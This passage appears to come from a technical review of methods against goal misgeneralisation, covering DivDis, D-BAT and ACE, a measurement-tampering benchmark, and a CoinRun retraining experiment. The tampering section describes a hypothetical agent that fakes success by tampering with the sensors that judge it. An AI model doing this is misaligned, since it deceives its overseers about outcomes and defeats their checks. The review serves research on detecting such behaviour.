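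The argument works well for some target sets. Suppose the first network has learned "red" and every target object is a red sphere or a blue cube. A second network that disagrees with the first on every object answers "no" for the spheres and "yes" for the cubes, which is the rule "cube". Pagliardini and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two features that predict the label equally well in training, provided the target set contains objects with one feature but not the other. But if the target set also contains many red cubes, the disagreement loss pushes the second network to answer "no" to those too, against the source labels.

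### ACE and selective disagreement

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, to encourage disagreement on only part of the target set. The user supplies a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate. With two heads there are two kinds of disagreement, written (0,1) and (1,0) according to which head gives which answer. For the first kind, the method scores every target input by

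$$s(x) = p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x)$$

and selects the $k$ inputs with the highest scores. By default, $k$ is half of $\bar r$ times the number of target inputs. The loss then treats the disagreement on those inputs as if it were correct:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top }k}\big[\log p_1(0\mid x) + \log p_2(1\mid x)\big].$$

A matching term covers the other kind of disagreement, and the remaining target inputs contribute nothing. The method repeats the selection for every batch and raises the bound from zero to $\bar r$ during training.

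Two heads that start with different random weights already differ slightly, and ACE amplifies their largest differences. The loss also rewards confidence, which moves each head's decision boundary away from the selected inputs and towards regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such regions. For example, a boundary between cows and camels would pass through a region with few pictures, while a boundary that mixed animal and background might cut through the middle of the cows on sand. The assumption is reasonable for animals, but the method depends on it to find concepts that people would recognise.

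Requiring equal amounts of both kinds of disagreement also excludes "red and cube" paired with "red or cube". When those two rules differ, "red or cube" outputs "yes" and "red and cube" outputs "no", so the opposite disagreement never occurs. For target sets in which one kind is much rarer, the researchers use a version that selects the highest scores from both kinds together. This version tolerates the imbalance but doesn't exclude that pair.

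Two of the paper's six authors, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, list the company Aligned AI as their affiliation, and the company partly funded the work. A footnote describes ACE as "patent pending" without naming the applicant.

### One pair of concepts under three losses

Suppose a target set has 1,000 inputs and two concepts that each output "yes" for half of them. The concepts disagree on 100 inputs, 50 in each direction, so the mix rate is 0.1. Each of the two combinations on which they agree makes up 45 per cent of the set, and each of the two on which they disagree makes up 5 per cent. The mutual information is

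$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

DivDis therefore penalises two heads that have learned exactly the right concepts. The loss would be lower if the second head also changed its answer on another 400 inputs, for any reason, because the two heads would then disagree half the time and their answers could be statistically independent.

D-BAT encourages disagreement on all 1,000 inputs, although the concepts disagree on only 100. If both networks give 99 per cent probability to the same answer, the loss for that input is about 3.9. If they give 99 per cent to opposite answers, it is 0.02. The correct pair therefore has a high loss on the 900 inputs where the concepts agree. A user can reduce this problem by giving the disagreement loss a small weight, but the right weight depends on the mix rate, which the user may not know.

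With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects 50 inputs of each kind. The correct pair already disagrees on exactly those inputs, so its loss is zero. With a bound of 0.5, it selects 250 of each kind, and the concepts agree on 200 of those. The table shows how much each loss penalises the correct pair as the mix rate changes.

| | Mix rate 0.1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis: information shared by the correct pair | 0.53 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
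| D-BAT: inputs on which the correct pair agrees | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| ACE with bound 0.1: selected inputs that are wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACE with bound 0.5: selected inputs that are wrong | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Daniels and colleagues prove the general version for two concepts. The correct pair has the lowest possible ACE loss if and only if the bounds do not exceed the true rates. The correct pair has the lowest possible D-BAT loss only at a mix rate of 1, and the lowest possible DivDis loss only at the one rate at which the concepts are independent, which is 0.5 when both are balanced.

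The result is weaker than it may sound because, as the researchers note, ordinary training on the source labels also gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss, along with every other pair that fits those labels. A low bound has a milder form of this weakness. At a mix rate of 1, any two heads that confidently disagree on a tenth of the inputs satisfy ACE with a bound of 0.1, whatever they do on the rest.

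The proof also assumes that the method selects inputs from the whole target set, but in practice it selects them from each batch. In most experiments, the researchers used batches of 64 target inputs, so a bound of 0.1 means selecting three inputs of each kind per batch. If the true mix rate is also 0.1, about 37 per cent of batches will by chance contain fewer than three genuine examples of a given kind, and the method will then train on false disagreements.

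### Choosing a head

Once the heads differ, DivDis can use a few labels to choose between them. In active querying, a person labels the few target inputs where the total difference between the heads' predictions is largest, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If there are two heads and one is always right, a single label is enough.

Random querying labels inputs without looking at the heads, so that people can do the labelling in advance. Many of these labels are wasted on inputs where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues prove that, with $N$ heads, the number of random labels needed to find the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$ is no more than about

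$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads, 95 per cent confidence and a difference of 50 percentage points, this gives about 35 labels. A difference of 10 points raises it to nearly 900. Adding heads is cheap by comparison, since going from 2 heads to 20 at the larger difference raises the number only to about 54.

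The researchers compared active and random querying on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying needed up to 32. They also tried a third option that needs no new labels, using a visualisation technique to show which region of a picture each head relies on. In the source pictures, one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so a person who knows that the photograph matters can choose the right head from a single picture.

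Users can also keep all the heads and treat disagreement as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT to train four networks to recognise five kinds of object, then tested them on pictures of other things. The combined D-BAT networks mostly gave their top answer a probability below 0.7, while an ordinary ensemble often gave more than 0.9. On pictures of the original five kinds, D-BAT was slightly less accurate, at 91.2 per cent against 92. A system that stopped when its networks disagreed could avoid acting on the wrong concept, but a person would still need to decide what it should do next.

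### Early results with complete correlations

In 2022, Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They removed the 240 of 4,795 training pictures that showed a bird on the wrong background, so that the background always matched the type of bird. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent. An ordinary ensemble of two classifiers reached 34.8 per cent, and using extra labels to choose between its members raised this only to 36.0 per cent. The labels helped DivDis much more because one of its heads had learned to recognise the birds.

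They made similar sets from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by pairing attributes such as a slightly open mouth and lipstick. The next table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, one of the methods that rely on exceptions, concentrates training on the group with the highest error.

| Intended feature and proxy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
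| Open mouth and lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| "Attractive" and smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair and high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy make-up and big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |

DivDis did much better than the other methods in most of these tests, but it did worse than ordinary training for wavy hair. It also did poorly on the standard CelebA task, where hair colour and gender are incompletely correlated. It scored 55.0 per cent there, whether or not it used labels for the exceptional groups to choose its settings. A method that retrains with extra weight on its own early mistakes scored 81.1 per cent with those labels and 40.6 per cent without them.

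DivDis also had difficulty when more than two features coincided. In one test, each picture combined four smaller ones of increasing difficulty, all of which predicted the label. With four heads, the most accurate head for each part scored 99.4, 75.1, 66.1 and 53.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A network trained on each part with suitable labels reached 99.7, 89.7, 77.4 and 68.7. The method barely learned the hardest feature, the one that simplicity bias makes a network most likely to miss.

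Pagliardini and colleagues found that D-BAT raised accuracy on the digits joined to cars and trucks from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent when the unlabelled target pictures came from the same source as the test pictures. When the target pictures showed other things, such as frogs and cats, accuracy reached only 58.0 per cent. On an easier version with coats and dresses, the two figures were 94.8 and 89.0 per cent. Unlabelled data can therefore help even if it doesn't contain the objects that matter, but it helps less when the intended feature is hard to learn.

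### When the mix rate changes

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that these early results depended heavily on the choice of target sets. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Their first example uses points in a square. The labelled points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, so a vertical boundary and a horizontal one separate them equally well. The vertical boundary is the intended one, but the first classifier has learned the horizontal one.

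If all the target points lie in the other two quarters, where the two boundaries always disagree, D-BAT finds the vertical boundary, but a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another finds a 45-degree diagonal. Only that line fits the training labels and disagrees with the first classifier on exactly half of the target points. The diagonal mislabels half of the target points. If the target points cover all four quarters evenly, DivDis finds the vertical boundary, and D-BAT finds the exact reverse of the first classifier, which contradicts the training labels.

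The same pattern appeared in images that join a digit to a car or truck. D-BAT did best when the digit and the photograph conflicted in every target image, and DivDis did best when they conflicted in half of them. At other proportions, each method lost up to 30 percentage points. Changing the weight of the disagreement loss did not make up for this drop.

The effect on average accuracy was much smaller in photographs of faces, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender the proxy.

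| Mix rate of the target set | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Each method did best where the theory predicts, but moving between mix rates of 1 and 0.5 lowered performance by less than 2 points. Performance fell sharply only at a mix rate of 0, where the target set contained no conflicts and so there was nothing to separate. Benoit and colleagues are right that the mix rate matters, but the 30-point losses may be typical only of artificial pictures.

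ACE addresses this part of the critique by making the assumption about disagreement explicit and adjustable. Daniels and colleagues tested it on six data sets with complete correlations, including fully correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, and varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1. They measured how well the two heads together recovered the intended concept and the proxy. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best of the methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.

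Part of ACE's advantage comes from how the researchers chose settings. They assumed that users have no target labels, so they tuned every method by its total loss on held-out data. This loss predicted accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it predicted accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the method. The comparison is fair for users with no target labels, but users with a few could probably tune the older methods better.

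A user still has to choose the bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of bounds and watching the loss on held-out data. The loss is an average over the selected inputs, so it should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and the method begins to select inputs on which the concepts agree. The signal was very strong on artificial pictures and moderate on realistic ones. The researchers set the cut-off knowing the true mix rate and the test results, and they call it somewhat ad hoc. The search also takes many training runs.

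### Waterbirds with some exceptions

If a source set contains a few exceptions, two heads that share its labels cannot both match every label. A head that classifies the background, for example, will disagree with the label of a waterbird on land. To measure the effect, Daniels and colleagues ran the methods on the original Waterbirds set, which has 240 exceptions, so the scores below are not comparable with the 82.4 per cent that DivDis achieved on the fully correlated version. In the last column, the second head learned from background labels instead of bird labels.

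| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst group | Worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | – |

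ACE with a bound of 0.5 has the highest worst-group accuracy, but its 3.2-point lead over DivDis is smaller than the 8.1-point error margin on the DivDis score. The ACE paper describes the method's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher, which is more than these figures support. The difference in background accuracy is much clearer. ACE's second head classified backgrounds well, while DivDis's second head was often wrong. This matters if someone has to inspect the two heads and decide which one learned the proxy.

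The bound made a large difference. About half of the target pictures in this set show a bird on the wrong background, so 0.5 was close to the true mix rate. A more cautious bound of 0.1 is safe according to the proof, but in this test it left ACE's worst-group accuracy hardly better than that of ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues had reported worst-group accuracies of 81.0 and 85.6 per cent for DivDis on the same set, depending on how they tuned it. Both are well above the 67.7 per cent in the table and above ACE's best score. Lee and colleagues tuned DivDis with labelled target data, which Daniels and colleagues did not allow, and this may explain some of the difference.

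### Why more heads do not solve the problem

A natural response to uncertainty about the intended feature is to train more classifiers and hope that one of them is right. Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose there are four target inputs and the correct answer to each is "yes", written 1111. Consider seven classifiers with these answers:

0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001, 0110

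Any two of the classifiers agree on at most two of the four inputs, so the set is as varied as DivDis would require, but none of them is right more than half the time. The proof extends this construction, which comes from coding theory, to larger sets, where almost twice as many classifiers as target inputs can all differ widely and still do no better than guessing.

A network's architecture and earlier training make it more likely to learn some features than others, and diversification succeeds when the intended feature is among the likelier ones. The same problem arises in counting the rules that fit the training labels, where a few labels are enough only if most candidate rules have already been ruled out. In DivDis and D-BAT, the choice of network rules out many of the candidates.

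Benoit and colleagues tested both methods with various network architectures and pretraining methods. Switching from the best network to the second best typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both of their data sets, and the one that scored highest on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, did badly in every case. On fully correlated Waterbirds, DivDis with its second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4 per cent. With three, four and five heads, it scored 51.7, 49.6 and 48.4. D-BAT's best score stayed at 57.1 throughout. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few.

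The best network can also depend on the target set. The researchers constructed two false rules for sorting photographs, both of which matched the true labels in training. A simple network tended to learn the first rule, and a ResNet, a common type of image network, tended to learn the second. In one target set, the first rule was always wrong and the second was right half the time. D-BAT scored 89.2 per cent there with the simple network and 56.7 per cent with the ResNet. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two rules, it scored 55.4 per cent with the simple network and 77.0 per cent with the ResNet.

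ACE does not answer this part of the critique. Daniels and colleagues used two heads throughout, with one type of network for all the realistic pictures and another for text. They did not test whether the results hold with a different type of network or whether extra heads recover extra concepts.

They do also concede that disagreement may not be enough to learn the intended concept. Heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing about something unrelated, as long as they still fit the source labels. Suppose the target pictures came from a different camera. A head could learn to detect the camera, give the correct label to pictures from the old one and change some of its answers for pictures from the new one. It would fit the source labels and disagree with the other head without having learned anything about birds. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in D-BAT, which fails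 when telling source pictures from target pictures is easier than learning a second feature. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the network's encodings of the two sets, but leave this to future work.

### Detecting tampered measurements

One of ACE's tests is closer to the worry behind goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an AI agent has to protect a diamond, and people judge its success by several sensors. The agent could keep the diamond safe or tamper with the sensors so that they report it is safe. "The diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" coincide whenever nobody has tampered with the sensors, and a system that learned the second concept would count successful tampering as success.

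The researchers used two existing benchmarks of this kind, one about a diamond in a vault and the other about short generated stories. Each has a trusted set without tampering and an untrusted set in which roughly a tenth of the examples are false successes. For each benchmark, they trained a small language model to predict the measurements, with 350 million parameters for the first and 1 billion for the second. ACE then trained two heads, using the trusted examples as its labelled source set and the untrusted ones as its unlabelled target set.

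Daniels and colleagues could choose a head without extra labels because the agent never tampers when the outcome is actually good. The two concepts can therefore disagree only when the measurements are good and the outcome is bad. The researchers used only that kind of disagreement in the loss, and the head they want is the one that outputs "bad" in those cases.

They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one. On both benchmarks, ACE beat DivDis, which beat two simple baselines. The best method was an older one that trains a classifier to recognise cases where the measurements contradict one another. It scored 0.961 on the stories and 0.985 on the diamond benchmark, where ACE came within about 0.01.

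The older method has an advantage because it learns from failed tampering, in which the agent altered some sensors and missed others, but it may lose this advantage if agents stop missing sensors. ACE ignores the individual measurements in the untrusted set, so it could still work against an agent that never misses one. Neither benchmark contains such an agent, so this is untested, though it is a reason to study ACE further. The untrusted examples are also generally harder than the trusted ones, which gives the heads more opportunity to disagree about something other than tampering.

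## The CoinRun experiment with concept extrapolation

The diversification experiments used classifiers, which only assign labels, so they do not show whether separating hypotheses can change what an agent pursues. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues retrained a CoinRun agent with an algorithm called ACE, two years before Daniels and colleagues published a loss function for an algorithm of the same name. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier work that applied diversification to reinforcement learning. The retrained agent collected more coins, but the experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation".

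### From one reward to two hypotheses

The researchers trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues did, on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. The ACE agent also began with levels of this kind, which supplied examples labelled by whether the situation gave a reward. Each example contained the two most recent frames of the game, which show how the agent is moving, and a grey bar whose shade represented the agent's action. Working out the reward was therefore an image classification task, much like the tests of DivDis and D-BAT.

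Next, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level, giving it at most 2,500 steps of new experience without any reward. ACE compared these images with the labelled ones and produced two candidate reward functions, $R_0$, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and $R_1$, which corresponded to getting the coin.

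The researchers dealt with this ambiguity in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$ without human feedback. For the other agent, a person would compare an image that scored high under $R_0$ with one that scored high under $R_1$, and pick the one that showed the intended outcome. The paper describes what an overseer would choose but reports no trial with people who did not already know the answer, though the choice is easy in CoinRun.

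With $R_1$ selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins. The game still gave it no reward, so it used its own estimate of $R_1$. The researchers then tested the agent on 50,000 different levels.

This procedure learns about the coin from labelled pictures and turns the result into a reward, without looking for a coin detector inside the trained policy. It could therefore work even if the standard agent had no encoding of the coin.

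### What the percentages measure

Armstrong and colleagues compared their agents with a scripted policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. Even this policy collected the coin in more than half of the levels, because it often ran into the coin on its way.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the scripted policy | Gain over the standard agent |
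|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted policy | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points | – |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 6.29 points |
| ACE agent with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 12.57 points |

The researchers call the last result "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". This compares the agents' gains over the scripted policy: the ACE agent's gain of 16.20 points is about 4.5 times the standard agent's 3.63. The ACE agent scored 12.57 points higher than the standard agent, collecting about 21 per cent more coins and missing about 31 per cent fewer.

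Subtracting the scripted policy's score is reasonable, since coins collected by accident aren't evidence of an agent's goal. But dividing one agent's gain over the script by the other's makes the result very sensitive to the choice of script. If the script had scored 50 per cent, the same two agents would have shown a 2.4-fold improvement, and if it had scored 58 per cent, a 12-fold one. The difference between the agents' scores would have been 12.57 points in either case.

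A better baseline would be the trained agent playing with an invisible coin. This baseline accounts for the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, which a script lacks. Langosco and colleagues used a similar comparison for the original agent. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score for the standard agent is quite different from the score in the original study. They report that an author of that study confirmed the baselines were different and considered their scoring reasonable.

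With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error on each percentage is only about 0.2 points, so luck in the choice of levels cannot explain the result. Variation between training runs might explain some of it, but the paper gives only one score for each kind of agent and does not report this variation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in their mazes that agents that differ only in their random seed can end up with quite different preferences.

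Two recorded levels give more direct evidence about the goal. In one, the standard agent leaves the coin behind and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. An agent that had only become better at running to the right would not go back. In the other level, which has monsters near the coin, the standard agent stays at the left, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin before the monsters can reach it. Two levels are too few to show how often the agents behave this way.

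### Extra experience and missing controls

The ACE agent had practised in levels with randomly placed coins before the test and the standard agent had not, so some of the gain could come from the practice itself. For example, an agent that stopped pressing against the wall and wandered about would pick up more coins by accident.

Armstrong and colleagues do not report the most useful control, which would be an agent trained for the same 100,000 extra steps in the same kind of levels, but with $R_0$ as its reward. If it still scored about 59 per cent, the gain would have to come from choosing the right hypothesis. If it scored 65 per cent, about half of the gain would come from something else.

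The prudent agent is a partial substitute. If it had as much extra training as the other ACE agent, which the paper doesn't specify, the 6.28-point difference between them comes from the change of reward, apart from any luck in training. The remaining 6.29 points could come from the coin's share of the averaged reward or from the extra training. The extra training alone probably explains little, because it was only a two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps and the new levels differed from the old ones only in where the coin was.

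A second control would train an agent for 100,000 steps on the true reward in the new levels. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.30 per cent of the test levels, perhaps because $R_1$ detects coins inaccurately, 100,000 steps are too few, or some levels are too hard for any agent trained this way. If an agent trained on the true reward also reached the coin in about 72 per cent of levels, $R_1$ would be nearly as good as the true reward. If it reached the coin in 90 per cent, a large part of the ACE agent's failures would be due to $R_1$. The paper reports neither this control nor a separate measure of how accurately $R_1$ detects coins. Both controls would have taken little compute compared with the original training.

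Touching the coin ends a level in the original game, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did in the new levels. If it did, the prudent agent could satisfy both hypotheses only by going to the end first and then coming back for the coin, which would give the monsters more chances to catch it and might explain its lower score. Ending the level at the coin could also have hinted to the agent that the coin was important. Armstrong and colleagues state that the agent received no reward information during exploration, "either explicitly or implicitly", but they don't explain how they ruled out this hint.

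It is also unclear whether such brief retraining replaces the old goal or only adds a new one. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents still valued features of the first object after training for just as long on a second object, even when the second object lacked those features. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the second object's other features less than they otherwise would have.

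Moving right plays a similar role in CoinRun. The agent starts at the far left, so getting a randomly placed coin usually requires moving right. If the pattern from the mazes carries over, retraining on $R_1$ could preserve or even strengthen the habit of moving right and weaken the attraction to the coin. The maze experiments tested colours and shapes, so this is only a guess. A simple check would be to start the retrained agent in the middle of a level with the coin to its left.

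### Is the problem solved?

Armstrong and colleagues write in their introduction that they have shown the goal generalisation problem to be "solveable". They are more careful in their conclusion, where they call generalisation in one test environment a good start. They expect ACE to solve many of the other standard tests and think it could scale to a full solution. They also see it as a strong candidate to beat benchmarks for generalisation beyond the training data, because it does not depend on a particular kind of model.

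CoinRun is a favourable case for the method. Two hypotheses were enough, one of them was exactly what the designers wanted, and a person could tell them apart from a single pair of pictures. The 50 exploratory levels also separated the coin from the wall, which the training levels did not. The experiment shows that ACE can find a useful second hypothesis in these conditions, even though the labels alone could not distinguish the two. It doesn't test what happens when there are dozens of candidate hypotheses, or when none of them matches the intended goal.

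The company's publicity made much stronger claims. Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, describes the company as the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark. Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive, predicts that autonomous vehicles will be able to drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they have never seen. The release compares the agent's discovery of the coin with what a human would do, but does not mention that a human chose between pictures.

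Kahn (2023), in the magazine report *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, adds the condition "if it holds up in real-world testing". He says ACE tests its two hypotheses against the new data until one fits. In the paper, however, the new data contained no rewards that could show which hypothesis was right, and a person chose between them. Armstrong and colleagues expect the agent to choose for itself eventually, but they leave this to later papers. Kahn also attributes the 59 per cent score to the previous best software, but it came from an ordinary agent that the researchers had trained for comparison.

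Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 exploratory levels and that the company was aiming for "zero shot" learning, in which a system works out the right objective the first time it encounters unfamiliar data. Kahn compares this with the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. He says that its training data had shown pedestrians only at crosswalks and that she was crossing elsewhere. A car cannot explore 50 streets and then have someone choose between two pictures. Zero-shot learning would remove the exploration, but the car would still need some way to choose between possible objectives.

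### Replies from the forum

The researchers also announced the result on an online discussion forum, where they mentioned another test. In the labelled pictures for that test, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. ACE reportedly separated the expression from the colour, although the colour was much simpler to learn.

One reader wondered how this could work without a lot of earlier training or task-specific knowledge, and how anyone could know that the choice was between expression and colour. The same question applies to CoinRun. A picture with a high score under $R_1$ may show the agent reaching a coin, but the person choosing it cannot tell whether $R_1$ responds to the coin, to its colour or to the absence of the end wall. The agent may therefore train on a function that depends on something other than what the person had in mind. The test scores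 in CoinRun are some reassurance, since an agent trained on a function unrelated to the coin would probably not have collected so many more coins. Designers of a system that acts outside a game would want that reassurance before it acts.

The same reader thought ACE resembled cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system treats a person's goal as unknown and learns about it from that person's behaviour. The reader asked how ACE would avoid the problems of that approach. Another reader asked what ACE was. The algorithm was proprietary, and the paper described its inputs and outputs but not how it turned one into the other.

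A third reply argued that misgeneralisation matters less than it seems. It claimed that AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can reliably do science and so improve itself. A system that can do science must be able to notice when its evidence fits two hypotheses and find a way to decide between them. If such a system saw a coin in the middle of a level for the first time, it would recognise the ambiguity, then try both options or ask someone. A system that can't do this would be less dangerous, unless it had other powers such as superhuman persuasion or control of weapons.

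The argument depends on a system acting on its understanding of its designers' intentions. An agent might work out that its designers wanted the coin and still run to the wall, because training had built that behaviour into its policy. Trying both options would not help in these levels either, since neither gives a reward, so the agent could only settle the question by asking. The reply is still a good reason to expect more capable systems to generate the right hypothesis, which Armstrong considers the hardest step.

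### Later tests in reinforcement learning

No one appears to have published a replication of the 2023 result, and an outside group could not have repeated it from the paper alone. Daniels and colleagues, whose team included four of the CoinRun paper's five authors, concentrated on image and text classifiers. They list monitoring untrusted models among the applications for future work, but not a return to game-playing agents.

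Other researchers have mostly tried different remedies. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using a language model to give corrective feedback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true reward is available in levels where it differs from the proxy. They leave the case where the goal remains uncertain in those levels to future work. ACE was meant to handle that case, which was still an open problem in 2025 for at least one group working on misgeneralising agents.

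The closest later experiment in CoinRun tested a different idea: letting an ordinary agent ask for help when it is unsure. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. Asking when it had little confidence in its own action always improved the first agent's score, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin.

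Trinh and colleagues then ran a control in which the agent asked for help at random moments. With the same amount of help, asking at random did clearly better than asking when unsure, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged the scene as unusual. Without that control, the confidence measures would have seemed to detect misplaced coins. The wrong-hypothesis control in the 2023 experiment is necessary for the same reason.

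An agent like their expert could also have served as an upper bound for ACE's performance, though the expert was not the best possible player. To see how much better the requests could be, the researchers trained two more policies in the test levels to decide at each step whether the original agent or the expert should act. Both combinations outscored the expert playing alone.

One of these policies took the game's images as input. It requested help in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The other took only the original agent's internal activations, and requested help in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin in view and 13.4 per cent without it. It seemed to request help near ledges, where coins often were, whether or not a coin was there. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the original agent does not represent the coin at all. If they are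 right, this supports ACE's use of images to learn about the coin instead of searching the agent for it. But the evidence is indirect, because a policy can fail to use information that its inputs contain.

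## Reading and changing the concepts a trained policy uses

Concept extrapolation gave the CoinRun agent a new reward without examining the features inside its network. Designers could instead examine and change those features directly. They could build an agent that has to use a list of named concepts to choose its actions, and delete any concept they don't want it to use. They could also search an ordinary network for the activations that correspond to each goal and change those. Researchers have deleted concepts from agents that play Atari games, and changed activations in a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained.

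### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a model that converts its input into a list of properties that people have names for, then makes its decision from that list. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, illustrate this with knee X-rays. One network estimates things a doctor would look for, such as the space in the joint and bony growths on the femur, and a second network grades the disease from those estimates. If $f$ is the network that estimates the concepts and $g$ the one that makes the final prediction, training minimises

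$$\mathcal{L}_Y\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\big(f(x),\,c\big).$$

The first term measures errors in the final answer $y$, the second measures errors in the concepts $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. People have to label the concepts as well as the answers, which is expensive, but a person can then correct a wrong concept by hand and see how the answer changes.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the idea to agents, which need to know how objects relate to one another as well as what they look like. Their agents choose each action in three steps:

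$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t.$$

The extractor $\omega$ turns the screen $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$, each with properties such as its type, size, colour, and current and previous positions. A fixed set of functions $\mu$ then calculates relations $\Gamma_t$, including the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects and the speed of each. From these, $\rho$ chooses the action $a_t$. During training, $\rho$ is a small neural network that learns from the reward. Afterwards, the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. In a skiing game, for example, one agent steered right because the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

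On nine Atari games, these agents generally did about as well as, or better than, ordinary networks trained with the same algorithm. An existing tool supplied the object lists, so the results show what an agent can do with accurate concepts, but not how well it would do if it had to extract them from the screen itself.

### Deleting the opponent in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a trained concept agent and found that the agent chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's. They then looked at how the opponent moved and saw that the game makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the agent was tracking the ball indirectly by following the opponent.

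The height of the opponent's paddle is a very accurate proxy for the height of the ball, with a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. It may even be the more reliable signal, since the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

To check their reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it play as before. The ball was still visible, but both the concept agent and the ordinary networks, which had learned from the screen alone, did no better than random play. The researchers had earlier made importance maps for the ordinary networks, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision. The maps marked both paddles and the ball, as expected of an agent that plays properly, but they could not show what the agent used each object for. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an earlier study of such maps, found a Pong agent that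 attended to little except its own paddle as it lined up a shot, and concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability.

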